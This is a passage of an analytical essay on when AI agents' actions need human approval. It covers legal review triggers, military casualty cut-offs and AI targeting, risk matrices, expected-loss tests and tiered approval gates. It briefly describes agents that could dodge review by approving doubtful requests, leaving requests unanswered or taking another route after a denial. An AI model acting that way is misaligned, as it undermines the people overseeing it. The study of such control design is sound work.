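| Colorado's 2026 law | Adverse outcomes in seven fields | Review afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable |
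| California's privacy rules | Significant decisions without real human involvement | An opt-out beforehand or, often, an appeal afterwards |
| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | A clinician decides beforehand |

Allowing people to appeal later requires much less human review than approving every decision in advance, because most people don't appeal. A later appeal is adequate if the person learns of the decision, can wait, and can get back what they lost. It is a poor substitute for prior approval when a patient needs treatment this week, or when the person doesn't know that there was a decision, such as when an agent never forwards an applicant's form. OMB warns that AI can create risks even when nobody notices a decision, including when a system silently declines to act.

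### Requiring approval only for refusals

SB 1120 lets software approve treatment on its own but requires a clinician to deny it. Colorado's right to human review likewise applies only to decisions that go against the person.

The best argument for this asymmetry is that people review the decisions where the organization has the least reason to be careful. If an insurer wrongly approves a treatment, it pays the bill, so it has good reason to look for such mistakes. If it wrongly refuses one, it saves money, while the patient suffers and may be too ill to appeal.

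Requiring human review only for refusals also saves a lot of work. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month, and its software would approve 9,000 and refuse 1,000. Reviewing only the refusals cuts the clinicians' work by 90%. If 4% of the software's approvals and 4% of its refusals are wrong, careful clinicians could prevent the 40 wrongful refusals, but the 360 wrongful approvals would go through.

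Most of those approvals might cost only money, which other customers would eventually pay through higher premiums. But some could injure the patient, for example by allowing unnecessary surgery or an addictive drug. If one wrongful approval in 20 injures the patient, then under this rule 18 patients a month would suffer harm that a clinician might have prevented. The insurer could reduce that number by also requiring human approval for a short list of dangerous treatments.

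Requiring a clinician's time for refusals but not for approvals can also change what agents do. An agent told to keep review costs down has a reason to approve doubtful requests. It could also avoid a formal refusal by leaving a request unanswered or offering something cheaper. SB 1120 deals with this by covering delays and modifications as well as denials.

Outside health insurance, approving a request is often more dangerous than refusing it. If the freight company rejects a haulier, the haulier loses some work, but if it accepts one whose trucks have bad brakes, other people on the road may die. Approving a loan can also harm the borrower if they can't repay it. A rule that requires human approval for "adverse" decisions therefore has to specify who might be harmed, and sometimes it has to cover both acceptances and refusals.

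Accepting and rejecting can't be treated as separate decisions when people compete for a limited number of places. An agent that picks one haulier from ten applicants also rejects the other nine. It makes more sense for a person to approve the selection criteria and check some of the rankings than to review each of the nine refusals.

### A cent each, one ruined supplier and a risk to strangers

Suppose a parcel company's agent changes how it rounds prices and overcharges ten million customers by one cent each, gaining the company $100,000. No customer is significantly affected, so a test like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR would not require human approval. A trigger based on the company's spending would not require it either, because the company is receiving money. Almost nobody will sue over a cent, so liability provides little deterrence.

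A $50,000 threshold would catch the overcharge if it counted the customers' combined losses. That total exaggerates the harm in one way, because taking $100,000 from one family would be far worse than taking a cent from each of ten million people. The better reason for human approval is that the company would keep taking money it isn't owed, which would add up to $1.2 million a year if it charges everyone monthly. The threshold should therefore count money that a policy takes from third parties as well as money the company spends.

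The second case harms a single small haulier, whose rate the freight company's agent cuts by 8%. The haulier earns $400,000 of its $500,000 annual revenue from the freight company and makes a profit of $25,000. The cut costs the haulier $32,000 a year, which turns its profit into a $7,000 loss. For the freight company, the change is below the $50,000 threshold and looks like a saving.

Most of the laws above would not help the haulier, because they protect individuals and it is a business. The haulier also chose to rely on one customer, and the old rate may have been too high. The freight company shouldn't have to keep every supplier in business. Still, a person might decide to phase in the cut over six months so that the haulier can find other work, which would cost the company at most $16,000 in delayed savings. A large rate cut could require human approval whenever the supplier gets more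 than half its revenue from the company. The company may not know that share, but it could ask suppliers or estimate it from how many of their trucks it books.

The last case has no identifiable victim. An agent proposes inspecting the trucks' brakes every four months instead of every three, which saves $200,000 a year. Suppose this adds 0.02 expected deaths a year, or one every 50 years on average. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the value US transport officials have used, the added risk costs the public $260,000 a year, more than the company saves. But the company would pay much less than that if its insurer covers most claims and doesn't notice the new schedule.

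Article 22 and Colorado's law would not apply to the new schedule, because it is not a decision about any particular person. The federal definition of high-impact AI would fit better, because it includes public safety. But a trigger can't require approval for every action that puts strangers at some risk, since driving any truck does that. The freight company could instead require approval for any policy that relaxes a safety measure, such as brake inspections, load limits or drivers' rest periods. The agents would not have to estimate deaths to know that they must ask, although the approver would want an estimate before agreeing.

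## Decisions to use lethal force

Armed forces estimate how many civilians a planned strike may harm and use the estimate to decide who must approve the strike. A strike that endangers no civilians may need only a mid-ranking officer's approval, while one that could kill 50 may need a government minister's. Few other organizations tie the rank of the approver so closely to the size of the expected harm.

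When a strike falls below a military threshold, a less senior person still approves it, but under proposals for AI agents, nobody approves an action that falls below a company's threshold. Raising a military threshold therefore moves decisions to less senior people, while raising the same threshold for an autonomous weapon would mean that no person approves those decisions.

### How the US military estimates civilian harm

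The American method is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all US forces. Analysts start with a rough, cautious check and refine it only if civilians might be in danger. Before an attack, they and the commander have to answer five questions:

- Has somebody positively identified the target?
- Are civilians or protected places within range of the weapon's effects?
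- Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
- If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
- Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analysis has five levels. At the first four, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they go on to the next level, where they mostly shrink the hazard area by restricting the weapon.

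| Level | What analysts add | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks on the target's identity, the rules of engagement, civilian uses and chemical or environmental dangers; a hazard area wide enough for almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A hazard area for precision-guided weapons as a class | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That combination |
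| 4 | Usually a delayed fuze, so that the ground or the target building absorbs fragments | That weapon with the delayed fuze |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | A strike within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

At the first three levels, the hazard area is meant to keep the risk of serious wounds below 10% for an unprotected person standing outside it. At Level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, and the limit is structural damage to less than 1% of a neighbouring building. A "high" result at any of these levels leads to more analysis rather than to a more senior approver.

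Level 5 produces the number that can send a strike up the chain of command. Analysts calculate it for each building or outdoor area at risk and add the results:

*casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. Suppose a block of flats near an arms store has 9,000 square feet of floor space, and 3,600 square feet (40%) lies in the outer half of the hazard radius, where the factor for people indoors is 0.25. If there are ten people per 1,000 square feet at night and three by day, the estimate is 9 casualties at night (3.6 × 10 × 0.25) and 3 by day (3.6 × 3 × 0.25 = 2.7, rounded up).

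Analysts compare these estimates with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The Defense Secretary or the President can set this number for each operation, and regional commanders may set their own if neither does. With a cut-off of 5, the strike on the arms store is rated "low" by day, so it needs no higher approval but is restricted to "day attack only". With a cut-off of 2, the strike is rated "high" at any hour and needs approval from the Defense Secretary or the President, unless they have delegated that power.

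The cut-off gives planners a reason to look for a less harmful way to attack, but also to look for a lower estimate. The estimates depend heavily on where an analyst marks the inner half of the hazard radius on the map. If the affected flats were inside it, the factor would be 1 and the estimates would rise to 36 and 11.

Even when the casualty estimate is low, commanders also refer some strikes to their superiors because of risks such as political consequences, damage across a border or the release of toxic chemicals. A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful, because the law of war forbids harm that is excessive compared with the expected advantage. Under a limit of 20, for example, commanders still may not kill 20 civilians to destroy a minor target. French doctrine, published by the forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014), likewise treats damage estimation as a tool to support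 decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

The estimate doesn't cover passers-by and passing cars that nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, or secondary explosions. Tank cannon and most aircraft guns don't need a formal estimate. When a target may soon disappear, a pilot or an observer on the ground can make a quick estimate, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode".

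The most serious omission is mistaken identity, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff blame for most incidents of collateral damage. Suppose 1,000 strikes each kill four people whom officers believe to be fighters, with no one else nearby, and 5% of the identifications are wrong. The estimates of civilian casualties would add up to zero, but the strikes would kill 200 civilians. The cut-off would not send any of these strikes to a senior commander.

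### Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them, according to *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), which reported on an assessment by the air commander, General Michael Moseley. The allies carried out about 20,000 strikes in the war, so roughly one in 400 needed Rumsfeld's approval.

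A 100% approval rate counts only the strikes that reached the top, so it can make approval look like rubber-stamping even when many targets were dropped or changed earlier. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes the journalist Andrew Cockburn calling approval from above "pretty much pro forma". Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* includes a senior US Central Command official's account of the earlier screening. Planners began with more than 11,000 aim points, dropped many, and changed others to reduce the harm. That left 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, which officers briefed all the way to President Bush, and 20 were hit.

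The two counts don't match, perhaps because the shorter list covered only targets that planners had picked in advance. In any case, if planners drop any strike they expect a superior to refuse, a strict approver and a careless one can both approve everything they see. Telling them apart requires knowing which strikes the planners changed or abandoned because of the threshold.

The casualty threshold worked least well when time was shortest, because it depended on a reliable estimate of casualties. American aircraft made 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. The four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. US forces located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, which were accurate only to within 100 metres. A Defense Department source said that Central Command hadn't made adequate casualty estimates for all these strikes because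 it felt it had no time.

A Central Command official said that the air force had reviewed strikes "with excruciating pain", and Human Rights Watch agreed that the process mostly worked well for targets planned in advance. Outsiders have had trouble checking what happened later. In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked whether officials in Washington still had to approve high-casualty strikes in Afghanistan. The published hearing record gives the answer only as "(DELETED)", according to Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009). In his question, Kerry put the old threshold at 50 deaths, not 30.

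### Raising, lowering and delegating the limit

In the later campaign against Islamic State, American commanders started with a much stricter cut-off of zero. They could hit a target, such as an isolated machine-gun post, only if they expected no civilian deaths, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reported that a strike at Hatra in Iraq broke this limit.

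The rules loosened in autumn 2015, after Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a more aggressive strategy. Vanden Brook reported in *Pentagon acknowledges riskier airstrikes, more civilian casualties* that officials first publicly acknowledged in April 2016 that commanders on the ground could authorize strikes that risked civilian casualties. For some targets, they could risk up to ten civilian casualties. Israel National News, citing USA Today, reported that more decisions went to General Sean MacFarland, who led the operation, instead of Central Command's headquarters, although high-risk missions still needed White House approval. Military Times reported that military lawyers oversaw operations to make sure they followed the laws of war.

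The US had changed both the casualty threshold and the rank of the approver. A junior commander may know the area better and decide faster, but is also under more pressure to win the immediate battle. The freight company would make a similar change, without moving any threshold, if it let any of its five approvers close a depot when previously only the owners could.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, objected that without such a number commanders lose the "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimates are rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

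Israel's forces also use tiers, with four risk levels that allow up to 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel and killed up to 1,200 people, military leaders let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when targeting the lowest-ranking fighters. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported this after a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

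An order the next day added a limit of 500 endangered civilians a day across all strikes, which 25 strikes at the individual limit would reach. Military leaders removed this cap two days later. Officials called the cap a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, thought that officers might mistake it for a quota they had to fill. An approval threshold carries the same danger if people treat it as an allowance.

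| Campaign | Civilian casualties a strike could risk | Who could approve within the limit | Who decided above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 deaths | Air commanders | Defense Secretary |
| Iraq and Syria, from autumn 2015 | Up to 10 for some targets | Commanders on the ground | White House for high-risk missions |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Mid-ranking officers | Senior generals, sometimes politicians, for a few strikes that endangered over 100 |
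| Gaza, from 5 November 2023 | 10, for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Mid-ranking officers | Officers needed special permission |

The limits depend on accurate estimates of how many civilians are present. Israeli officers often lacked time to watch a building, so they divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate what share of each sector's residents had left. They then assumed that people had left the target building at the same rate. In November 2023 a strike that the military said was aimed at a tunnel hit a house where 16 people had lived before the war. If 80% of the neighbourhood had gone, this method would have given an estimate of about three people inside, which is within every limit except zero. But relatives had moved in and there were 52 people in the house, of whom at least 42 died, according to two brothers who survived.

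The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but told the Times that its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to Hamas's use of tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians. Kingsley reports that the military didn't answer questions about the phone-based model.

### Strikes in self-defence

Soldiers under fire can't wait for an analyst to measure floor space, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that their method doesn't limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. Commanders must still use no more force than a decisive response requires.

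The self-defence exception is necessary, but the person who wants to strike is also the person who invokes it. In November 2021 the New York Times reported that an American special operations unit in Syria had claimed self-defence to avoid the longer approval process. An Air Force officer who reviewed the unit's strikes told the paper that by late 2018 about 80% of them were classed as self-defence. The unit also claimed self-defence for a 2019 strike at Baghuz that killed dozens of people. Central Command called it legitimate self-defence, and an Army general who reviewed it in 2022 found that the ground commander had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war.

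A high share of self-defence strikes doesn't prove abuse, since the unit's Syrian allies were often in close combat. But when most actions go through the emergency route, the ordinary approval rule has little effect. An organization can limit use of the emergency route without closing it by recording the reason at the time, having someone outside the unit compare that reason with video afterwards, and treating a rise in use as a warning. The freight company could apply the same checks to agents that skip approval because a load is about to spoil.

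### AI in targeting

In most known cases, AI has helped people find targets, but a person has ordered the strike. During the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars.

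Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against claims that AI has already made strikes safer. It doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used the software remains secret.

Human approval means less when the approver depends on a machine for the facts. Israeli officers used automated systems to combine phone calls, satellite images and other data, and the checks varied between units. Three officers told Kingsley's team that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant if his name was in a database called Lavender. The military denied that this was its policy and said that officers always verified what the systems produced. If the officers' account is right, the most important decision was made when a person or a machine added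 the name to the database, well before anyone approved a strike.

Witnesses warned the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had already raised concern about the Pentagon's plans for AI targeting. A Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*), but this comment isn't evidence that AI chose the school as a target.

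### What governments have promised

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It does require senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

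Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Many want a binding requirement of "meaningful human control", but the talks work by consensus, so a single country can block it. The phrase also leaves open whether a person must approve each target, or may approve an area and a type of target and let the weapon select targets within those limits.

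In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments made separate statements about human control of AI. The statements differ, and without agreed wording neither country can easily show that the other has broken its word. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had been more specific about nuclear weapons, both affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use them. That covers the launch decision but not necessarily the warning systems that inform it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's report of incoming missiles formally makes the decision, but has little chance to check the report.

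### Defence against incoming missiles

Requiring human approval to launch an interceptor can cause deaths when a missile is approaching. Suppose a radar detects a missile 40 seconds before it would hit a base, and the defenders must launch an interceptor at least 25 seconds before impact. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision. If the crew needs 30 seconds to examine the evidence before approving the launch, the approval will come too late.

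Weapons that fire automatically can also kill people by mistake. In April 2003, an American Patriot missile-defence battery, which can fire automatically, apparently shot down a US F-18 fighter. In Scoop's *Air Component Command Briefing April 5, 2003* (2003), Moseley told reporters that he didn't yet know the cause and wouldn't blame a commander who was in a moving fight with missiles in the air.

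Whether automatic fire saves lives depends on which aircraft it might shoot down by mistake. If a real missile would kill 50 people and a mistake would kill a plane's crew of two, firing saves lives on average when the chance of a real missile is above 2 ÷ (50 + 2), or about 4%. If the object might be an airliner with 200 people on board, the chance has to be above 200 ÷ (50 + 200), or 80%. Both figures assume the interceptor never misses.

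A person can't make this calculation in 15 seconds but can make it in advance. A commander could allow automatic fire for the next six hours, but only at objects heading for the base above a certain speed, and only after civilian flights have left the area. An operator could still watch the system and stop it. Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach. It exempts from senior review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons target objects such as missiles and not people.

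### The number of deaths, the act of killing and who answers for it

The cut-off value makes it possible to rank strikes numerically, but it counts only civilians. A strike that kills 40 soldiers scores zero, and so does an autonomous weapon that kills a single soldier without any human decision. Many opponents of such weapons object to the second case because they believe a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

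The main objection to requiring a human decision is that the requirement would be hard to defend if it led to more civilian deaths. People disagree about whether a human decision to kill has value apart from its accuracy. Better evidence about AI targeting could settle the matter for people who care only about the number of victims, but not for those who object to an AI making the decision at all.

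A third view is that approval exists so that somebody answers for the deaths. Rumsfeld's record looks better on this view, because a senior politician who approves all 50 proposed strikes has still accepted responsibility for each one. But responsibility means little if nobody outside can see the decision or act on it. Kingsley reported that by December 2024 only two Israeli officers were known to have lost their posts over the air campaign in Gaza and nobody had faced charges, although the military said a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes.

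The safest rule for an armed force that uses AI agents is to require human approval for every decision to kill, because this rule doesn't depend on an estimate that may be badly wrong. The expected number of civilian deaths can then determine how senior the approver must be. A person should also have to approve marking somebody as a target, since mistaken identity causes many of the deaths that the estimates miss. Missile defence needs an exception, but a person should approve the limits of that exception in advance, and the system should not be able to widen them.

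## Combining several criteria into one test

An action can matter a great deal by one criterion and hardly at all by the others. For example, raising an agent's payment limit costs nothing and takes seconds to undo, but it changes who controls the company's money. An organization whose criteria are money, its own structure, irreversibility, effects on outsiders and the use of force has to combine the results into a single decision to act or wait for human approval.

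A test can combine several criteria using a list, a score or an estimate of expected loss. A list sends an action to a person if it meets any one of several conditions. A score adds or multiplies the action's ratings on each criterion. An expected-loss test compares what a review would probably save with what it would cost.

### Lists on which one condition is enough

The escalation formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is a short list:

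*ask a person if confidence is below a set level, OR the action is on the irreversible list, OR its cost exceeds the autonomous budget*

The autonomous budget is the most an agent may spend without asking. If the freight company sets the confidence level at 90% and the budget at $50,000, an agent must ask before it guesses at a smudged address, deletes the customer archive or pays the $3 million fuel bill.

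The confidence condition depends on how sure the agent is, regardless of the action's consequences. It requires a person to review a $40 parcel if the agent is unsure, but requires no review when the agent is confident and wrong about something important. The formula also leaves out effects on outsiders and changes to the organization, so a confident agent could report a driver for theft or raise another agent's payment limit without asking anyone.

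*Think Before You Act* (2026) requires an agent to stop if a rule prohibits the action, if nobody can undo it, or if the agent is truly unsure whether the rules permit it. OpenAI's guide for agents that operate a computer instead lists kinds of action: purchases, sending data, destructive changes and other steps that are hard to reverse. Typing sensitive information into a form counts as sending it. Software can recognize most of these actions without estimating anything.

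The owners can fill a gap in the test by adding a condition. At the freight company, 20 of the 50,000 daily actions are high-consequence. The result there might look like this, using invented figures and assuming that no action meets more than one condition.

| Conditions on the list | Requests per day | High-consequence actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and commitments of $50,000 or more | 40 | 12 |
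| The same, plus wider permissions for agents | 70 | 15 |
| The same, plus destroying the only copy of a record | 95 | 17 |

Lowering the payment threshold to $5,000 also caught 17, but it took 900 requests a day.

If meeting any one condition on a list is enough to require approval, adding a condition can never exempt an action that previously needed approval. But it never reduces the approvers' workload either, and a company that adds a condition after every mishap will eventually overwhelm them. Twenty new conditions that each stop another 50 actions a day would add 1,000 daily requests. Narrower conditions help, such as requiring approval for a message only if it goes to an outsider *and* admits liability.

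### Scores that let one rating hide another

The company could instead rate every action from 1 to 5 on four criteria and require human approval for any action that averages 3 or more.

| Action | Money | Organization | Irreversibility | Outsiders | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an agent's payment limit to $5 million | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Two-year contract with a new warehouse operator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |

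The contract waits for human approval and the new payment limit goes through, because the limit's three low ratings outweigh its 5 in the average. Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them widens the gap. Adding a criterion can even make an average more lenient. If the company also rated the use of force, the contract would get a 1, its average would fall to 2.6, and it would no longer wait for approval.

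*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads invoices and bank statements, calls a weighted score "transparent but compensatory", meaning that good results can offset bad ones. It recommends using scores only as secondary summaries, alongside hard gates that a system must pass regardless of its total. It also considers multiplying the scores, so that a single bad result lowers the total more. This works when the numbers measure quality, but when they measure danger, a low number on one criterion can mask a high number on another.

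*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) applies the same principle to whole agents. It proposes a document for each agent that states what the agent may do, under which controls and on what evidence. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement doesn't get this document, however good its average performance. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likewise keeps mandatory security rules outside its score for a plan, which is the plan's expected value minus weighted amounts for computing cost, expected failures and human attention. The organization sets the weights as a matter of policy, so it has to decide, for example, how many dollars an hour of a person's attention is worth.

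Scores can also accumulate over time. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes rating each action of a military agent from 0 to 1 for irreversibility and adding up the ratings. When the total reached a set budget, a person would have to reauthorize the agent. This would catch a series of moderately irreversible actions. But with a budget of 3, an agent could take three completely irreversible actions before it had to pause, so the most serious actions need a separate rule.

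### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

The most familiar way to combine criteria into one score is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell contains a number or a label such as "low" or "high". Many companies already have one and might use it to decide which actions need approval.

One cell of a risk matrix can cover very different risks. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a cell combines a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year with a severity of one to ten deaths. The highest risk in that cell has 100 times the expected deaths of the lowest.

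*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example based on an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably happen often enough for the top frequency rating. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

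The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. For example, a grid might have two rows and two columns, with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. If every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, a hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. It is rated medium, although its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its risk is about 0.14. Under this formula, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so the grid ranks them less accurately than random guessing would.

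*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that this pattern is common because organizations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. The freight company's large but reliable fuel payment and its cheap but doubtful parcel also fit the pattern.

Krisper adds that the numbers in a matrix are only labels for ranks, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. A review described by the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that the order of two risks can depend on whether high or low scores mean danger. Suppose that, on a scale where 5 is the worst, one hazard rates 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, and another rates 5 and 1. The products are 9 and 5, so the first hazard looks worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is the worst, the first hazard still rates 3 and 3, but the second rates 1 and 5. The products are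 still 9 and 5, but the lower number now means more danger, so the second hazard looks worse.

Defenders mostly accept the mathematics but still find risk matrices useful. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values them for getting quick results in workshops and for presenting data, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues tested for the problem using 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit in Canada. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix put none of the real medium risks below a low one. Such errors appeared only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the trend. However, risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000.

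They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions and not drive them. This is a reasonable defence of using matrices in meetings, where somebody can object to a silly ranking. It doesn't help much with an approval trigger, because the software acts on the label without discussion. The freight company's owners could use a matrix when they discuss what belongs on their list, but the agents shouldn't act on its output.

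### When a review is worth its cost

An expected-loss test uses actual amounts and probabilities instead of ratings. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the harm if it is, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of the review.

- Expected loss without review: *p × L*
- Expected loss with review: *c + p × (1 − d) × L*

Review is worthwhile when it gives the smaller total, which simplifies to:

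*p × L × d > c*

If the reviewer catches every mistake, the test becomes *p > c ÷ L*. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites work on it from 1977. Both *c* and *L* can be measured in time instead of dollars. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error results in a loss of ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 4.5%.

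The freight company could apply the test to a common, minor decision and a rare, serious one. In the serious case, an agent proposes changing the bank account that receives the company's monthly fuel payment. The figures are invented.

| | Guess at a smudged address | New bank account for the fuel supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm if wrong | $40 | $3,000,000 |
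| Chance that a reviewer catches it | 60% | 90% |
| Expected saving from review | $12 | $27,000 |
| Cost of review | $30 | $100 |
| Review? | No | Yes |

A rule based only on confidence would get both cases wrong, because it would stop the parcel and let an agent that was 99% sure change the bank account.

The test's weakness is that it depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. If the agent put the chance of fraud at 1 in 100,000, the expected saving would fall to $27 and the new account would go through. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, estimated how accurate eight language models believed their predictions to be on tasks such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. After one of them was trained to calculate expected costs, its choices were almost perfect when the researchers supplied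 an accuracy figure, but only about 84% correct when it had to estimate the figure itself. These models are no longer among the strongest, but the result suggests that it is easier to teach a model to calculate expected costs than to estimate the probabilities accurately.

Telling a model what is at stake can also distort its estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers saw a rule with a heavy penalty for mistakes, and their decisions were worse on average than rejecting everything. The models also gave probabilities under a prompt that penalized both kinds of mistake equally. When ordinary software applied the heavy-penalty rule to those probabilities, losses fell for all four models. A company should therefore ask the model only for the probability and let simple code do the multiplication.

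Past records can replace the agent's estimate for common actions but not for rare ones. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Reviewing the new bank account is worthwhile unless the chance of fraud is below 1 in 27,000. By the same formula, showing that the chance is that low would take about 81,000 honest changes in a row, or more than 6,000 years at one a month. For rare decisions, it makes more sense to work out the break-even probability. A person should then review the decision unless someone has good reason to believe the true probability is lower.

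The cost of a review isn't fixed either. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay to other work in the queue, so a busy approver should examine only riskier items. Errors can also spread when later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that without this spread, it is best to review either every action of a given type or none. With it, reviewing some of them can be best even when a single mistake does less harm than a review costs. In one example, expected harm is a third of the cost of review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. This is a good argument for reviewing a sample of routine work.

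The test counts only the mistakes a review catches as its benefit, so it gives no weight to the owners' wish to make some decisions themselves, such as closing a depot. It also requires a dollar figure for every harm, which is hard to set for damage to a driver's reputation and much harder for a decision to kill.

### Tiered designs

Most designs published in 2026 sort actions into tiers rather than applying a single yes-or-no test. Some actions need no check, some get an automatic check, some need a person's approval, and some are forbidden. In Huang and Zhou's "Approval Gate", software blocks anything that matches a deny rule, lets through anything that matches an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) varies the kind of approval with the action's impact. An analyst countersigns medium-impact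 actions, while a named person must approve the most serious ones and record a justification.

OpenAI puts an automatic reviewer between its coding agent Codex and the user. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

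| Design | Free | Automatic check | A person approves | Forbidden | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhou | Actions on the allow list | None | Everything on neither list | Actions on the deny list | Reversibility and impact |
| *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* | Reversible research and sorting | None | Medium-impact and grave actions, in two tiers | None | Type of action, severity, confidence and reversibility |
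| OpenAI's Codex | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions that leave the sandbox | A few that the reviewer denies | Denied actions, unless the user steps in | Whether the action leaves the sandbox, then the reviewer's judgment |

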